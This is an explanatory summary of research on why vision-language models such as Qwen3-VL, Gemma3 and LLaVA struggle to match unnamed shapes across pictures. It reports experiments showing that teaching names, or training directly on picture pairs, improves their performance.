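The model did worse on everything without a name. Written reasoning narrowed the gap between the model and the probe on named parts but made the model's answers about squiggles much worse. In one published example, a smaller Qwen model described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and then wrongly chose another squiggle that it described the same way.

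Besides having names, a star and a circle look less alike than two squiggles do. The probe also did worse on squiggles, which suggests that they are harder to tell apart. The probe's figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

To test whether names mattered, Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B to name the same squiggles in single pictures, without any practice at matching them across pictures. Its direct score on the matching task rose from 29.0 per cent to 62.8 per cent with random strings as names, 70.2 per cent with people's names and 86.0 per cent with ordinary words such as "brick". The model then identified both the marked shape and option D as bricks in its reasoning. Names also helped Gemma3-4B, but random strings worked best for that model, with a score of 65.1 per cent.

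Some of this gain may have come from practice at seeing the squiggles, because the probe's accuracy rose too. Still, the model's reasoning shows that it used the names.

Gideoni and colleagues found that a vision-language model can fail to name things in pictures if it hasn't been trained to link the pictures to the names. They trained a version of the model LLaVA without any captioned pictures of certain things, including zebras. Its vision encoder had already learned to classify zebras, and its language model had already learned what a zebra was. Even so, the combined model described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe". It named the missing things in only 21.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 87.3 per cent after normal training.

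These results fit CREATE, where Yang and colleagues found that cue words raised every model's score by at least 30 points. But models can also learn to compare pictures without names. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles. It then matched 98.7 per cent of new squiggles of similar complexity and 99.0 per cent of simple mazes, which it had not seen in training. Models therefore seem to depend on names because of how developers usually train them, not because of a limit on what they can represent.

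Aligning image embeddings more closely with language may help relational reasoning less than recognition. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. Versions whose image embeddings were organised more like the language model's did better on several tests that vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. But this similarity had almost no correlation with performance on Bongard problems made of geometric shapes. The problems may have been too hard for all 37 versions, which would hide any benefit.

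Matching a squiggle to itself also requires only the relation "same", so a model can use any label for it. To link an armadillo to Kevlar, the model needs a name that it associates with knowledge about the animal. If it had learned to call an unfamiliar armoured animal a "brick", it could find the animal again in another picture, but it could not use that name to recall what the armour was for.
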